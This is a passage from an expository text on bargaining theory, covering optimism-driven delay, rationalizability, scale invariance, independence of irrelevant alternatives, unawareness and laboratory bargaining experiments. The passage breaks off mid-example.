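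Disagreement about whether talks will break down is less harmful. If a breakdown would leave both players with nothing, they settle at once, however far apart their estimates of the risk are. Each player's estimate works like a personal discount rate, and neither gains by waiting to find out who was right. The agents with different breakdown rates in the earlier example made incompatible demands, but neither knew the other's estimate.

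### Deadlines and waiting to persuade

Optimism causes delay if it is due to end suddenly. Suppose the deadline is three rounds away, delay costs 10 per cent a round, and each player gives itself a 70 per cent chance of making the final offer. By then the 100 units they are dividing will have shrunk to 72.9, so each expects about 51 from waiting. Together they expect about 102, more than the 100 available now, so they wait for the deadline. According to Yildiz, last-minute settlements are common in real negotiations and in the laboratory. The wait can destroy up to about half of the sum, and the players know from the start that they will wait.

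Learning is another cause of delay. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz (2004) kept the rest of the model but let the players revise their forecasts as they saw who made the offers. A player who expects to be in a strong position also expects events to convince the other player of this, so both wait to agree.

For example, suppose A initially thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of making any given offer, while B thinks A's chance is 30 per cent. The difference, 0.4, is the level of optimism. Each treats its initial belief as if it rested on ten past rounds. If A makes five of the next ten offers, A's estimate falls to 60 per cent and B's rises to 40 per cent, which halves the optimism.

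With a delay cost of 1 per cent a round, Yildiz's formulas imply that these players will wait between four and nine rounds. They settle when learning has slowed so much that another round of evidence is no longer worth the delay. Their optimism is still substantial then, and would take almost 400 rounds to become negligible. If their initial beliefs had the weight of a hundred past rounds instead of ten, they would start out just as optimistic but learn so slowly that they would settle at once.

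Ali (2006) showed that with three or more parties, constant optimism can cause delay even without learning. If three people are each certain of making the next offer, their total expectations rise and fall as one works back from the deadline. Rounds in which a deal is possible then alternate with stretches in which it isn't. The loss from these delays disappears as offers become more frequent.

Lawsuits combine optimism, a deadline and a flow of evidence. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* (2019) mentions Pennzoil v. Texaco, which the companies settled for $3 billion after spending several hundred million dollars on legal costs. Yildiz's review also covers Yasutora Watanabe's analysis of malpractice cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999. Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning in court at 96 per cent, while defendants put it at 30 per cent. The actual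 figure was about 50 per cent. The model also reproduced the delays fairly well, with an average of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement in the model and 7.4 in the data. But Watanabe inferred the beliefs by fitting a model in which optimism and learning cause the delay, so these figures don't rule out other explanations.

### Small changes in beliefs about beliefs

All these models assume that each side knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Nobody could check an infinite series of such statements. In 2007, Weinstein and Yildiz showed in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that a model's predictions can depend heavily on the statements left unchecked.

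The theorem is about rationalizable actions. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, where that belief gives positive probability only to actions that are themselves rationalizable. Many games have several such actions. In the demand game, A can justify demanding 70 by expecting B to demand 30, or 50 by expecting B to demand 50.

A game in which two players choose whether to attack illustrates the theorem. If both attack, each gets 0.4. A player who attacks alone loses 0.6, and a player who stays out gets 0. Each player's best reply is to match the other's action, so both actions are rationalizable.

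Rubinstein's e-mail game adds doubt about the payoff from a joint attack, which is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4. Only player 1 learns the payoff. If it is −0.4, nobody should attack. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has an even chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

If player 2 has received nothing, the payoff was probably −0.4, and player 2 stays out. If player 1 has sent a message and received no reply, there is a two in three chance that the message never arrived and that player 2 is staying out. Attacking would then earn at most 0.4 × 1/3 − 0.6 × 2/3, or about −0.27, so player 1 also stays out. The same reasoning applies however many messages a player has received. After a thousand messages, both players know that the payoff is 0.4, know that the other knows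 it, and so on through about a thousand levels, but staying out is still the only action they can justify.

If the alternative payoff is 1.2 instead of −0.4, attacking is best whatever the other player does. A player who has received no message now attacks, and the same reasoning leads to the opposite result, so attacking is the only rationalizable action after a thousand messages. The players' beliefs match those in the first version through about a thousand levels. The two versions differ only in the alternative payoff, which both players have ruled out.

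Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this holds for games in general. In a game with a finite number of actions, any rationalizable action is the only rationalizable action in some nearby model, where the players' beliefs almost match the original ones up to whatever finite level one chooses. Risk dominance, which selects staying out here, therefore can't give a prediction that survives every small change in the model. Neither can payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is better for every player, in this case attacking.

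*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2009) studies bargaining with alternating offers, where the only equilibrium without empty threats is close to an equal split for patient players. For any division and any date, such as 90–10 in the seventh round, there is a nearby model in which that outcome is the only rationalizable one and the players are almost certain that it will occur. Two agents could therefore have the same payoff table and agree on everything their designers could check, yet still have incompatible demands as their only rational choices.

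The theorem assumes that for every action there is some conceivable payoff that would make it best regardless of what the other player does. Penta (2013) objects that this is too demanding in many settings, because some facts about payoffs are common knowledge. Which models count as nearby is also disputed. Kajii and Morris required a nearby model to give the original payoffs a high probability from the outset, whereas the e-mail story gives them only one half. Under Kajii and Morris's requirement, no nearby model makes attacking the only choice, and only staying out, the risk-dominant action, can be singled out. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that in many real situations there was no earlier stage at which to assign that probability, and the players simply have the beliefs they have.

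The theorem also needs players who can reason through any number of levels. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, let players suspect slightly that somebody's reasoning stops at a finite level. Some players then have several rationalizable actions, and so do all players whose beliefs are close enough to theirs.

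## Does the selected agreement depend on how each side's utility is scaled?

A unit of A's utility is not necessarily worth the same as a unit of B's, because a utility function describes only how one person or program chooses between gambles. The examples so far have hidden this by measuring both payoffs in money. B is indifferent between 50 units of money for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, so if 100 units have a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, then 50 units have a utility of 0.5. The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary. If they were 7 and 3, the utility of 50 would be 5, and B would rank every gamble as before. Nash fixed the zero point by assigning a utility of 0 to failing to agree, but each side's unit remained arbitrary.

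The choice of unit makes no difference to the Nash solution. Multiply B's utility by a positive number c and add a constant k. The proof takes two lines:

B's gain becomes (cb + k) − (ct + k) = c(b − t).

The product becomes c × (a − s)(b − t), which is largest at the same agreement as before.

The same is true for A, whose c and k can be different. A rule is scale invariant if changes like these never alter the agreement it selects. The constant k drops out of any rule that depends only on gains, so only the choice of unit can affect which agreement such a rule selects.

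Unlike a change of scale, a change in B's attitude to risk can change the agreement. Suppose neither side has a fallback, and B is indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. B's utility could then be the square root of its money, and the Nash solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3 instead of 50 each. B now chooses differently between gambles, so the theory treats this as a different negotiation.

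### Doubling B's scale

Now let both payoffs be linear in money again, with no fallback on either side, but write B's utility as twice its money, so that 50 units count as 100. Four rules then give these divisions, A's share first:

| Rule | B's utility equals its money | B's utility is twice its money |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
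| Equal-gains solution | 50, 50 | 66.7, 33.3 |
| Highest total utility | any exact division | 0, 100 |

The solution Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 selects the efficient agreement that gives each side the same fraction of its best feasible gain. Doubling B's scale raises its best gain from 100 to 200 and its gain from an equal split from 50 to 100, so the fraction is still one half. The equal-gains solution then gives A twice as much money as B, or 66.7 of the 100 units. A rule that maximises total utility gives all the money to B, because each unit moved from A to B lowers A's utility by 1 and raises B's by 2.

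If A's 40 units are its disagreement payoff, the Nash solution is 70–30 on either scale. The equal-gains solution moves from 70–30 to 80–20.

Two agents can therefore agree on the equal-gains rule, the money and the fallbacks, and still make claims that don't add up to the amount available. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and both fallbacks are zero. If A counts B's money double and B counts it once, A claims 66.7 and B claims 50. The claims total 116.7, so the deal fails. If they swap scales, A claims 50 and B claims 33.3, which leaves 16.7 units unclaimed.

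Normalising both scales, so that each side's disagreement payoff is 0 and its best feasible gain is 1, removes the freedom to choose units. Each side's normalised gain is then the fraction it gets of its best feasible gain, and equalising these fractions gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Two agents who both do this will agree about the unit, but they must also agree about the best feasible gains, which depend on the agreements each one lists. Suppose A's model leaves out every agreement that gives B more than 60. B's best gain is then 60 and A's is still 100, so equal fractions give A 62.5 and B 37.5. If B's model lists every division, B still claims 50, and the deal fails again because the claims total more than 100.

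### Should a rule compare the two sides' gains?

Scale invariance appeals to people who think nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the economist Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Money makes the comparison look easier than it is because both sides already use it as a unit.

Nash also gave an example without money, in which Bill and Jack can barter nine objects. A table lists what each object is worth to each of them, in numbers that Nash described as arbitrary. Under the Nash solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The equal-gains solution is the same trade, except that Jack keeps the knife with a probability of 7/8, which gives each of them an expected gain of 6.75. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would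 not change his preferences, but it would lower that probability to 1/5, so the equal-gains outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argued that a useful theory of bargaining needs more than each side's ranking of the agreements, which doesn't show how strongly a side prefers one agreement to another. In the division of 100 units, suppose we replace A's payoff a by a²/100 and B's payoff b by 100 − (100 − b)²/100. Each side still ranks the agreements in the same order, so a rule that uses only rankings would have to choose the same agreement as before. Every exact division also turns into another exact division, so the set of available payoffs is unchanged and the rule would have to choose the same pair of payoffs as before. It can't do both if it chose the 50–50 division, because that agreement now pays 25–75. Among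 exact divisions, only the two that give one side everything keep the same payoffs.

The theory therefore has to use strength of preference within each person, but whether it may also compare strength between people is disputed. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a split at the core of bargaining theory. On one view, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions follow, utility numbers have no meaning beyond a single person's choices. On the other, which the equal-gains and total-utility rules require, the numbers measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

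In 1977, Kalai gave a reason for comparing the two sides' gains, based on negotiations that proceed in steps. Suppose A and B first make an interim deal over a pot of 60 units, where B keeps only half of its share. They then bargain over the full 100 units, with the interim deal as the fallback. The Nash solution gives A 30 and B 15 in the first step, then splits the remaining 55 units equally, so A ends with 57.5 and B with 42.5. If they had bargained over the 100 units all at once, it would have given them 50 each. The equal-gains solution gives each side 20 in the first step and 50 at the end, the same as in a single negotiation.

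Kalai showed that if the result must not depend on the steps in which the sides bargain, and a few milder conditions hold, the two sides' gains must always be in a fixed ratio. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) uses a similar condition on sequences of problems to show that the solution must equalise gains on some pair of utility scales. Neither result determines the ratio or the scales. An agent that accepts the argument still has to decide whether one unit for A goes with one unit or two for B, and another agent that accepts the same conditions may decide differently.

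Requiring scale invariance rules out the equal-gains solution, which meets several of the usual requirements and, Rachmilevitch notes, fails only this one. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, objects to the requirement itself, arguing that it does not really follow from rationality and that it "destroys the language in which interpersonal comparisons would have to be expressed". If A is rich and B is starving, a scale-invariant rule cannot take into account that a unit matters more to B, except through B's choices between gambles. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) defends Nash-like rules when the aim is to reflect bargaining power, but questions scale invariance when there is already an outside standard of welfare, as there might be for an arbitrator.

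Shapley tried to derive a comparison of the two sides' utilities from the solution instead of assuming one. Under his condition, an outcome is acceptable only if, for some choice of scales, both sides gain equally and no other outcome has a higher total utility. If Jack's utilities are multiplied by 2.4, the trade that Nash selected gives Bill and Jack 12 each, and no other trade totals more than 24. In two-party bargaining, Shapley's condition selects the Nash solution. The Nash solution therefore implies a rate of exchange between the two utilities, but that rate depends on the available agreements and doesn't measure whose need is greater.

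### What people do when they can see each other's money

The scale of B's utility can change because an analyst writes the same preferences with different numbers, or because the facts change, so that B now gets two cents per token instead of one. A scale-invariant rule that depends only on utilities has to treat the two cases alike. Roth and Malouf (1982) pointed out in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* that this makes such rules testable, because an experimenter can change the facts and see whether the agreement changes.

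In an early test, Nydegger and Owen asked pairs of students to divide 60 poker chips face to face. A chip was worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. Symmetry and efficiency predict 30 chips each when the chips are worth the same to both players, and scale invariance predicts that doubling their value to one player won't change the split. All ten pairs instead agreed on 40 chips for the player with one-cent chips and 20 for the other, which gave each player 40 cents.

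This test assumes that utility is linear in money, which game theorists did not find persuasive. Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment removed the assumption by having players bargain over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a personal prize. If they reached no agreement, they won nothing. Since each player either wins the prize or does not, we can set the utilities of those two results at 1 and 0. The utility of 40 tickets is then exactly 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Changing the size of a prize changes only the scale of that player's utility, so Nash's theory predicts 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's.

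In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When each player knew only their own prize, they split the tickets almost equally, with an average difference of 2.5 tickets. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received on average about 35 more tickets than the other. Equal expected winnings would have required a difference of 50, or 75 tickets to 25. But Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that agreements in these games tended to cluster around two points, equal tickets and equal expected money, so the average combines two groups.

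The 1979 results fit both the Nash solution and a simpler habit of splitting chips equally when players can't see each other's money. Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment tested these explanations by changing the exchange rate between the players' chips. In some games, each additional chip for the second player meant two fewer for the first, so the first could have up to 150 chips and the second up to 75. Scale invariance predicts 75 and 37.5. Players who did not know the value of each other's chips mostly settled on 50 each, and the average difference between their shares was between 2 and 7 chips, far from the predicted 37.5. Hiding the money did not restore scale invariance, because players could still compare numbers of chips.

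The units in which players count their winnings also matter. In another experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan, players bargained over lottery tickets for prizes in chips, which they could later exchange for money. According to Crawford, players who knew the size of each other's chip prizes, but not what the chips were worth, split the tickets about equally. When they also knew the chips' value in money, agreements moved about halfway towards equal expected winnings. Money and chips played the same part in the rules, so a theory based only on the structure of the game can't explain why knowing the money values changed the agreement but knowing the chip prizes did not.

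### Who knows, and who knows that they know

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge of the prizes affects the agreement. Two players again divided 100 lottery tickets, one playing for a $20 prize and the other for $5. Giving 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player would equalize their expected winnings at $4 each. Every player knew their own prize, and the experimenters varied who knew the other's and whether it was common knowledge who knew what.

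Agreements at or near 20–80 became common only when the $5 player knew both prizes. It made little difference whether the $20 player did. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, gives the share of negotiations that failed:

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge who knew what | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
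| Both players | 17% | 26% |

In the worst case, the $5 player asks for 80 tickets, arguing that its prize is so small. The $20 player can't tell whether this is true and doubts it. The $5 player doesn't know that the doubt is honest and may take it for a bargaining ploy, so neither gives way. Roth calculates that in the conditions without common knowledge, the $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached a deal, but failed to reach one so often that their average winnings were no higher than those of $5 players who knew less.

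These failures are hard to reconcile with Nash's theory, because under that theory each negotiation was an equal division between players with complete information. They look more like the result of agents with different models making incompatible claims. If one player aims for equal tickets and the other for equal money, they claim 50 and 80 tickets, and both get nothing.

A defender of Nash could argue that a player who dislikes unequal winnings cares about the other's prize as well as its own tickets, so the tickets don't measure its utility and the experiment doesn't test the theory. Roth and Malouf reply that if we may revise the players' utilities after seeing what they agreed, no result could count against a bargaining theory. Crawford adds a reason to doubt that the players simply wanted to be fair. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, and both players knew this, the $20 player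 usually refused to reveal its prize. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most still accepted 50–50. Crawford interprets this as coordination, in which the players used a shared idea of fairness to find a common agreement. With the $20 prize hidden, equal tickets was the only such idea available to both.

Later experiments with larger groups had similar results. For *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo play the owners of virtual chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, and the farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how heavily eggs were taxed and how many hens the owner kept if there was no deal. The results violated scale invariance, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted them poorly. The most frequent agreement gave both owners the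 same money. In five of the twelve situations, an equal split of the money left one owner worse off than no deal. Some still chose it, though rarely when it meant giving up 62 per cent or more of the no-deal payoff. Many of these people were therefore equalising final amounts rather than gains, so the equal-gains solution also describes them imperfectly.

*On welfarism and scale invariance* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2025) varied the zero and the unit of the utility scale separately. Agreements generally stayed the same when only the zero moved, and changed when the unit did. But scale invariance held when the relevant facts about each side were private. Together with the chip experiments, this suggests that people divide equally in whatever unit both of them can see, so the agreement depends on the scale only when both sides can see it.

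## Do agreements that nobody chooses affect the one that is selected?

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each side's share depends on its best feasible gain, which usually comes from an agreement the other side would never accept. An agent's list of possible agreements contains many like this. Two agents can assume the same fallbacks and utility scales and still make incompatible claims because one lists more possible agreements.

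Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. A law then forbids any agreement that gives B more than 50. The Nash solution is still the 50–50 split, which has the largest product of gains (2,500). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes from 50–50 to 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B, because it gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain, and B's best gain has fallen from 100 to 50 while A's is still 100. B loses 16.7 units even though the law still allows the 50–50 split.

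### Independence or monotonicity

Nash required his solution to stay the same when other agreements are removed, as long as the disagreement point doesn't change. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021) explain in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining* that parties who would settle on an agreement when it has many alternatives should find it no less attractive when some of those alternatives are removed.

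Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, recall an objection that Luce and Raiffa made in 1957. The most a player could hope to get may set the player's "levels of aspiration", and so affect what the player will accept. Before the law, each side gave up half of what it could have hoped for by accepting a 50–50 split. After the law, A still gives up half but B gives up nothing, so A has a reason to ask for more.

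Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set changes so that A's best payoff stays the same but, for any given payoff to A, B can now get at least as much as before. Monotonicity requires that B not end up with less.

The Nash solution can break this requirement. Suppose the possible agreements are (75, 75), (100, 0), (0, 100) and lotteries between them. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select (75, 75). If a contract that pays A 100 and B 70 is added, along with lotteries that include it, A's best payoff is still 100, and for every positive payoff to A, B can now get more than before. The Nash solution selects the new contract because it has the largest product of gains, 7,000, so B's payoff falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side about 76.9. A defender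 of the Nash solution can reply that A's payoff rises by a third while B's falls by only a fifteenth.

Only one rule satisfies Nash's conditions, and only one satisfies those of Kalai and Smorodinsky. Since the two rules differ, no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity as well as efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The equal-gains solution satisfies independence and monotonicity, as Navarro and Veszteg note, but it is not scale invariant.

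Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* also justifies the Nash solution without independence, replacing that condition with the Suppes–Sen principle, a widely accepted test of distributive justice. One outcome is better than another on this test if, after swapping who gets what where necessary, it gives each side at least as much and one side more. Neither 80–20 nor 50–50 is better on the original scales, but scale invariance lets us count each of B's units as two, so the outcomes become (80, 40) and (50, 100). Swapping the second gives (100, 50), which is better than (80, 40) for both sides. We can find a scale like this whenever one agreement has a larger product of gains than another, so the Nash solution is the only agreement that never loses such a comparison. The argument depends on scale invariance, so someone who thinks the two sides' gains are comparable need not accept it.

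### Adding an agreement

Suppose the law is gone and a joint project that pays A 120 and B 20 becomes possible. The product of these gains is 2,400, which is less than the 2,500 from a 50–50 split, so the project alone wouldn't be selected. But if lotteries are possible, A and B can mix the project with the agreement that gives B everything. If they choose the project with probability p, A's average payoff is 120p and B's is 100 − 80p. The product is largest when p is 0.625, which gives A 75 and B 50.

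The effect of the project depends on what else the agent's model allows:

| Agent's model of the agreements | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Equal-gains solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the project | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Includes it, without lotteries or side payments | 50, 50 | 54.5, 45.5 | 50, 50 |
| Includes it, with lotteries | 75, 50 | 66.7, 55.6 | 60, 60 |
| Includes it, with side payments | 70, 70 | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |

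The second row uses a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for lists without lotteries. This version maximizes the smaller of the two fractions. The project raises A's best gain to 120, which raises A's share even though nobody chooses it. In the last row, A and B carry out the project for certain, and A pays B 50 out of its 120.

Suppose both agents use the Nash solution with lotteries, but B has overlooked the project. In the unanimity game, A names the lottery, B names 50–50, and they get nothing. In the demand game, A demands 75 and B demands 50. B would think these demands impossible to meet together, but they are compatible because the Nash solution happens to give B the same amount in both models. If A has overlooked the project instead, both demand 50 and A misses out on 25. Demands can also be incompatible when both agents know about the project. If A's model allows lotteries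 and B's allows side payments, they demand 75 and 70, a total of 145, but they can share at most 140.

Coarse lists of offers cause similar mismatches. Suppose A has its fallback of 40 again, without the project, and considers only multiples of 25. The best product of gains on its list is 35 × 25 = 875, so A demands 75. B considers multiples of 10, where 70–30 is best, and claims 30. Their claims exceed the total by 5, so the deal fails. With multiples of 20, the Nash solution doesn't pick a single division, because 60–40 and 80–20 tie. Galeotti and colleagues point out the same problem for a menu with only two contracts, (40, 60) and (60, 40). A rule that treats the players symmetrically cannot choose one contract over the other, but it could choose a coin toss between them if lotteries are allowed.

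Nash avoided some of these problems by assuming that the feasible set contains all lotteries and that only the utilities matter. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (De Clippel, 2009) restates Nash's theory in terms of the goods themselves. Nash's result then also requires that the outcome not depend on the parties' preferences over infeasible agreements. A version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky result holds only if the parties may bargain over several goods.

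### One issue at a time

Negotiators often settle issues in sequence, and each settlement rules out some of the agreements that were possible before. Suppose the 100 units consist of 60 in cash and 40 in equipment. A and B first agree that A will get 40 of the cash and B 20, but nothing takes effect until they also settle the equipment. A's final total must then be between 40 and 80, and B's between 20 and 60. Under the Nash solution, A gets 10 of the equipment and B gets 30, so each ends up with 50, the same as if they had negotiated over everything at once. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the total in proportion to the most each could gain, 80 for A and 60 for B, so A gets 57.1 and B gets 42.9.

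The Nash solution is unaffected because settling the cash removed only agreements that it would not have selected and left the fallback unchanged. Ponsati and Watson argued for the solution on this basis in *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions*. Their agenda independence axiom requires a rule to predict the same outcome whether the parties settle the issues together or in sequence, with nothing taking effect until the end. They proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a weak form of issue-by-issue monotonicity.

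If the cash deal were instead final at once, it would become the fallback, like the interim deal in Kalai's example, and the Nash solution would leave A with 60 and B with 40. Two agents that both use the Nash solution will therefore want different divisions of the equipment if one treats the first settlement as provisional and the other treats it as final.

The order of the talks makes no difference if the parties never connect the issues, but then they lose the chance to trade one for another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this can cost. They apply the Nash solution to a person who is unsure which of two moral theories is right, and treat the theories as the bargainers. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. The first theory cares mostly about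 the donation, and the second mostly about not killing. These are the scores, with the first theory's score first:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The theories disagree about each choice. If Jenny considers the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives both theories an average score of 0. If she considers them together, the solution is to let two die and give to reduce extinction risk. Each theory then scores 9, because it concedes only the choice that matters less to it.

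Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare this to the "problem of small worlds" in decision theory. No one can include every other choice they will ever make in a model of a decision. They argue that a usable theory should give about the same answer for any reasonable choice of what to include, because no smaller model is privileged, and that the Nash solution does not. Two negotiators could fail to reach a deal for the same reason. If A treats wages and pensions as one package and B treats them as two disputes, they can agree about every payoff and still propose different deals.

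An agreement that nobody would defend can also change the outcome by moving the fallback. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah is choosing between four grant applications, which score (10, 10), (20, 0), (15, 9) and (−50, 0) on two moral theories. Suppose the theories have equal weight and the fallback is each theory's worst score on the list, which gives (−50, 0). The Nash solution then selects the first application, whose product of gains is 60 × 10 = 600, over the third, with 65 × 9 = 585. If we delete the fourth application, the fallback becomes (10, 0) and the Nash solution selects the third. The solution still satisfies independence, which applies only when the fallback stays fixed. They therefore see a reason to calculate the fallback from the efficient options alone.

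### Agreements that one side has not thought of

B may leave the joint project off its list because B has never thought of such a project, which economists call unawareness. This differs from uncertainty, because B can ask whether A really has 40 units elsewhere but can't ask about a project it hasn't conceived of. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, give the example of Lockheed in 1975, where an engineer came across a Soviet mathematician's method for calculating how visible a surface is to radar. This led to the stealth fighter. A buyer who had never thought of such a design could not have requested it in a tender.

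The side that knows more does not always gain by telling the other. Under the Nash solution with lotteries, A would mention the project, because doing so would raise A's payoff from 50 to 75. But if only B knew of the contract worth (100, 70), B would not mention it, because doing so would reduce B's payoff from 75 to 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B would gain from mentioning that contract, but A has a reason to keep quiet if B does not realise that it could get more than 50 units, because A gets 66.7 until someone corrects the mistake. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) contains a comparable case, in which one side designs a menu of contracts without having thought of every kind of agent it might be dealing with. One kind of agent earns more by choosing from that menu than by making the designer aware of the possibility it has missed.

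Pram and Schipper design a procedure that rewards people for sharing what they are aware of. Participants report what they know, a mediator tells everyone about the possibilities raised in the reports, and participants may then expand their reports. This continues until nobody has anything to add. If only one participant brings the group up to its final level of awareness, the rules compensate that person. The procedure relies on the fact that people can hide awareness but can't exaggerate it, since nobody can describe an idea they don't have. The other participants have to pay for the reward, so people who suspect that they are missing something may be reluctant to take part.

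Players can also fail when both know every option. Feinberg (2021), in *Games with Unawareness*, represents such a situation as a collection of games, one for how each player sees the game, one for how each thinks the other sees it, and so on. In one example, Alice chooses a row and Bob a column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
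| Bottom | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

The full game's only Nash equilibrium is middle and left, which gives each player 2. Both players know the whole table, but Alice thinks Bob doesn't know about the bottom row. In the game she thinks he sees, which lacks that row, top and centre is an equilibrium that gives each player 3. She therefore expects him to play centre and plans to play bottom, which would give her 4. Bob knows that she thinks he is unaware of the row, so he expects her to play bottom and chooses right. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1, so both do worse than in any equilibrium of either game.

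### What people do when the list changes

In a chicken-farm experiment, Navarro and Veszteg used taxes to remove agreements. When the two farms were identical and each owner would keep 30 hens if they failed to agree, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally. In another round, one owner paid a 66 per cent tax on earnings above 75, the amount each owner earned from an equal split. The tax cut that owner's highest feasible earnings from 120 to about 90, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given that owner about 66 hens and the other 84. The overwhelming majority still chose 75 each, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires.

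The test of monotonicity used a harsher tax. Without it, the most common agreement in one situation paid both owners 100. The tax applied to one owner's earnings above 45, which ruled out this agreement, and the taxed owner earned significantly less on average. The subjects could satisfy both independence and monotonicity because they violated scale invariance. But anyone who splits money equally whenever possible would also pass the independence test, so it shows little about how people treat irrelevant agreements when no equal split is available.

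Galeotti and colleagues tested this more directly. Their 272 subjects negotiated in pairs for two minutes over a menu of two or three contracts, and earned nothing if they did not agree on one. Lotteries were not available. The researchers added a third contract to see whether it would make one of the original two, the target, more popular:

| Original contracts (target second) | Added contract | Chose target before | Chose target after | Chose added contract |
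|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 60), (60, 40) | (80, 20) | 46% | 55% | 3% |
| (40, 120), (65, 55) | (55, 45) | 75% | 88% | 0% |
| (40, 120), (65, 55) | (50, 50) | 75% | 73% | 14% |
| (40, 120), (60, 60) | (50, 50) | 92% | 90% | 0% |

In the first row, the added contract turns the target into a compromise. In the second, nobody chose the added contract, which is worse than the target for both players, but adding it still moved agreements towards the target. A second experiment with new subjects found similar increases, from 46 to 54 per cent and from 72 to 89 per cent. These results contradict independence for the group as a whole, but not for any particular pair, because subjects changed partners between games.

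Neither bargaining solution predicts the result in the second row. The Nash solution selects (40, 120) whether or not the menu includes (55, 45). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't change either, because adding a contract that is worse for both players leaves their best feasible gains unchanged. A rule that uses only rankings does better. It selects a contract that both players rank first or, if there is none, one that both rank first or second, and so on. With two contracts on the menu, (40, 120) and (65, 55) tie. With (55, 45) added, the first player ranks (40, 120) last, while (65, 55) is first for one player and second for the other, so the rule selects (65, 55). But the rule predicts an effect in every game, and Galeotti and colleagues found one only in some. The added contracts made almost no difference when an original contract paid both players the same, unless that payment was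 low. When the equal contract paid 50 each instead of 60, making it a compromise raised its share from 69 to 77 per cent.

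## Which differences in presentation did Harsanyi and Selten require a theory to ignore?

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory to give a game the same solution however the game is described. The solution shouldn't depend on the order in which a menu lists the contracts, the names it gives them, or the currency of the payoffs. A theory may give a different solution when a contract is added to the menu, because that makes it a different game. Galeotti and colleagues made this kind of change, and it altered what people agreed on even though few or none of them chose the added contract.

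Van Damme traces Harsanyi and Selten's theory to three postulates. The theory must recommend exactly one strategy to each player in every game, its recommendations must be self-enforcing and so form a Nash equilibrium, and it must apply whatever the context in which the game arises. Harsanyi and Selten called this last postulate the assumption of endogenous expectations, because players must work out what to expect of each other from the game's mathematical structure alone. A custom of equal division or a record of past deals can affect the solution only if the modeller represents it as a payoff, a strategy or a piece of information.

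### When two descriptions count as one game

Two games are isomorphic if we can make them identical by renaming the players and strategies and applying a positive linear transformation to each player's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant). Isomorphic games have the same structure, so the theory must give them matching solutions.

Take the unanimity game in which A and B name either 70–30 or 50–50, and A falls back on 40 if they name different splits. Subtract 40 from each of A's payoffs, then divide everybody's payoffs by 10:

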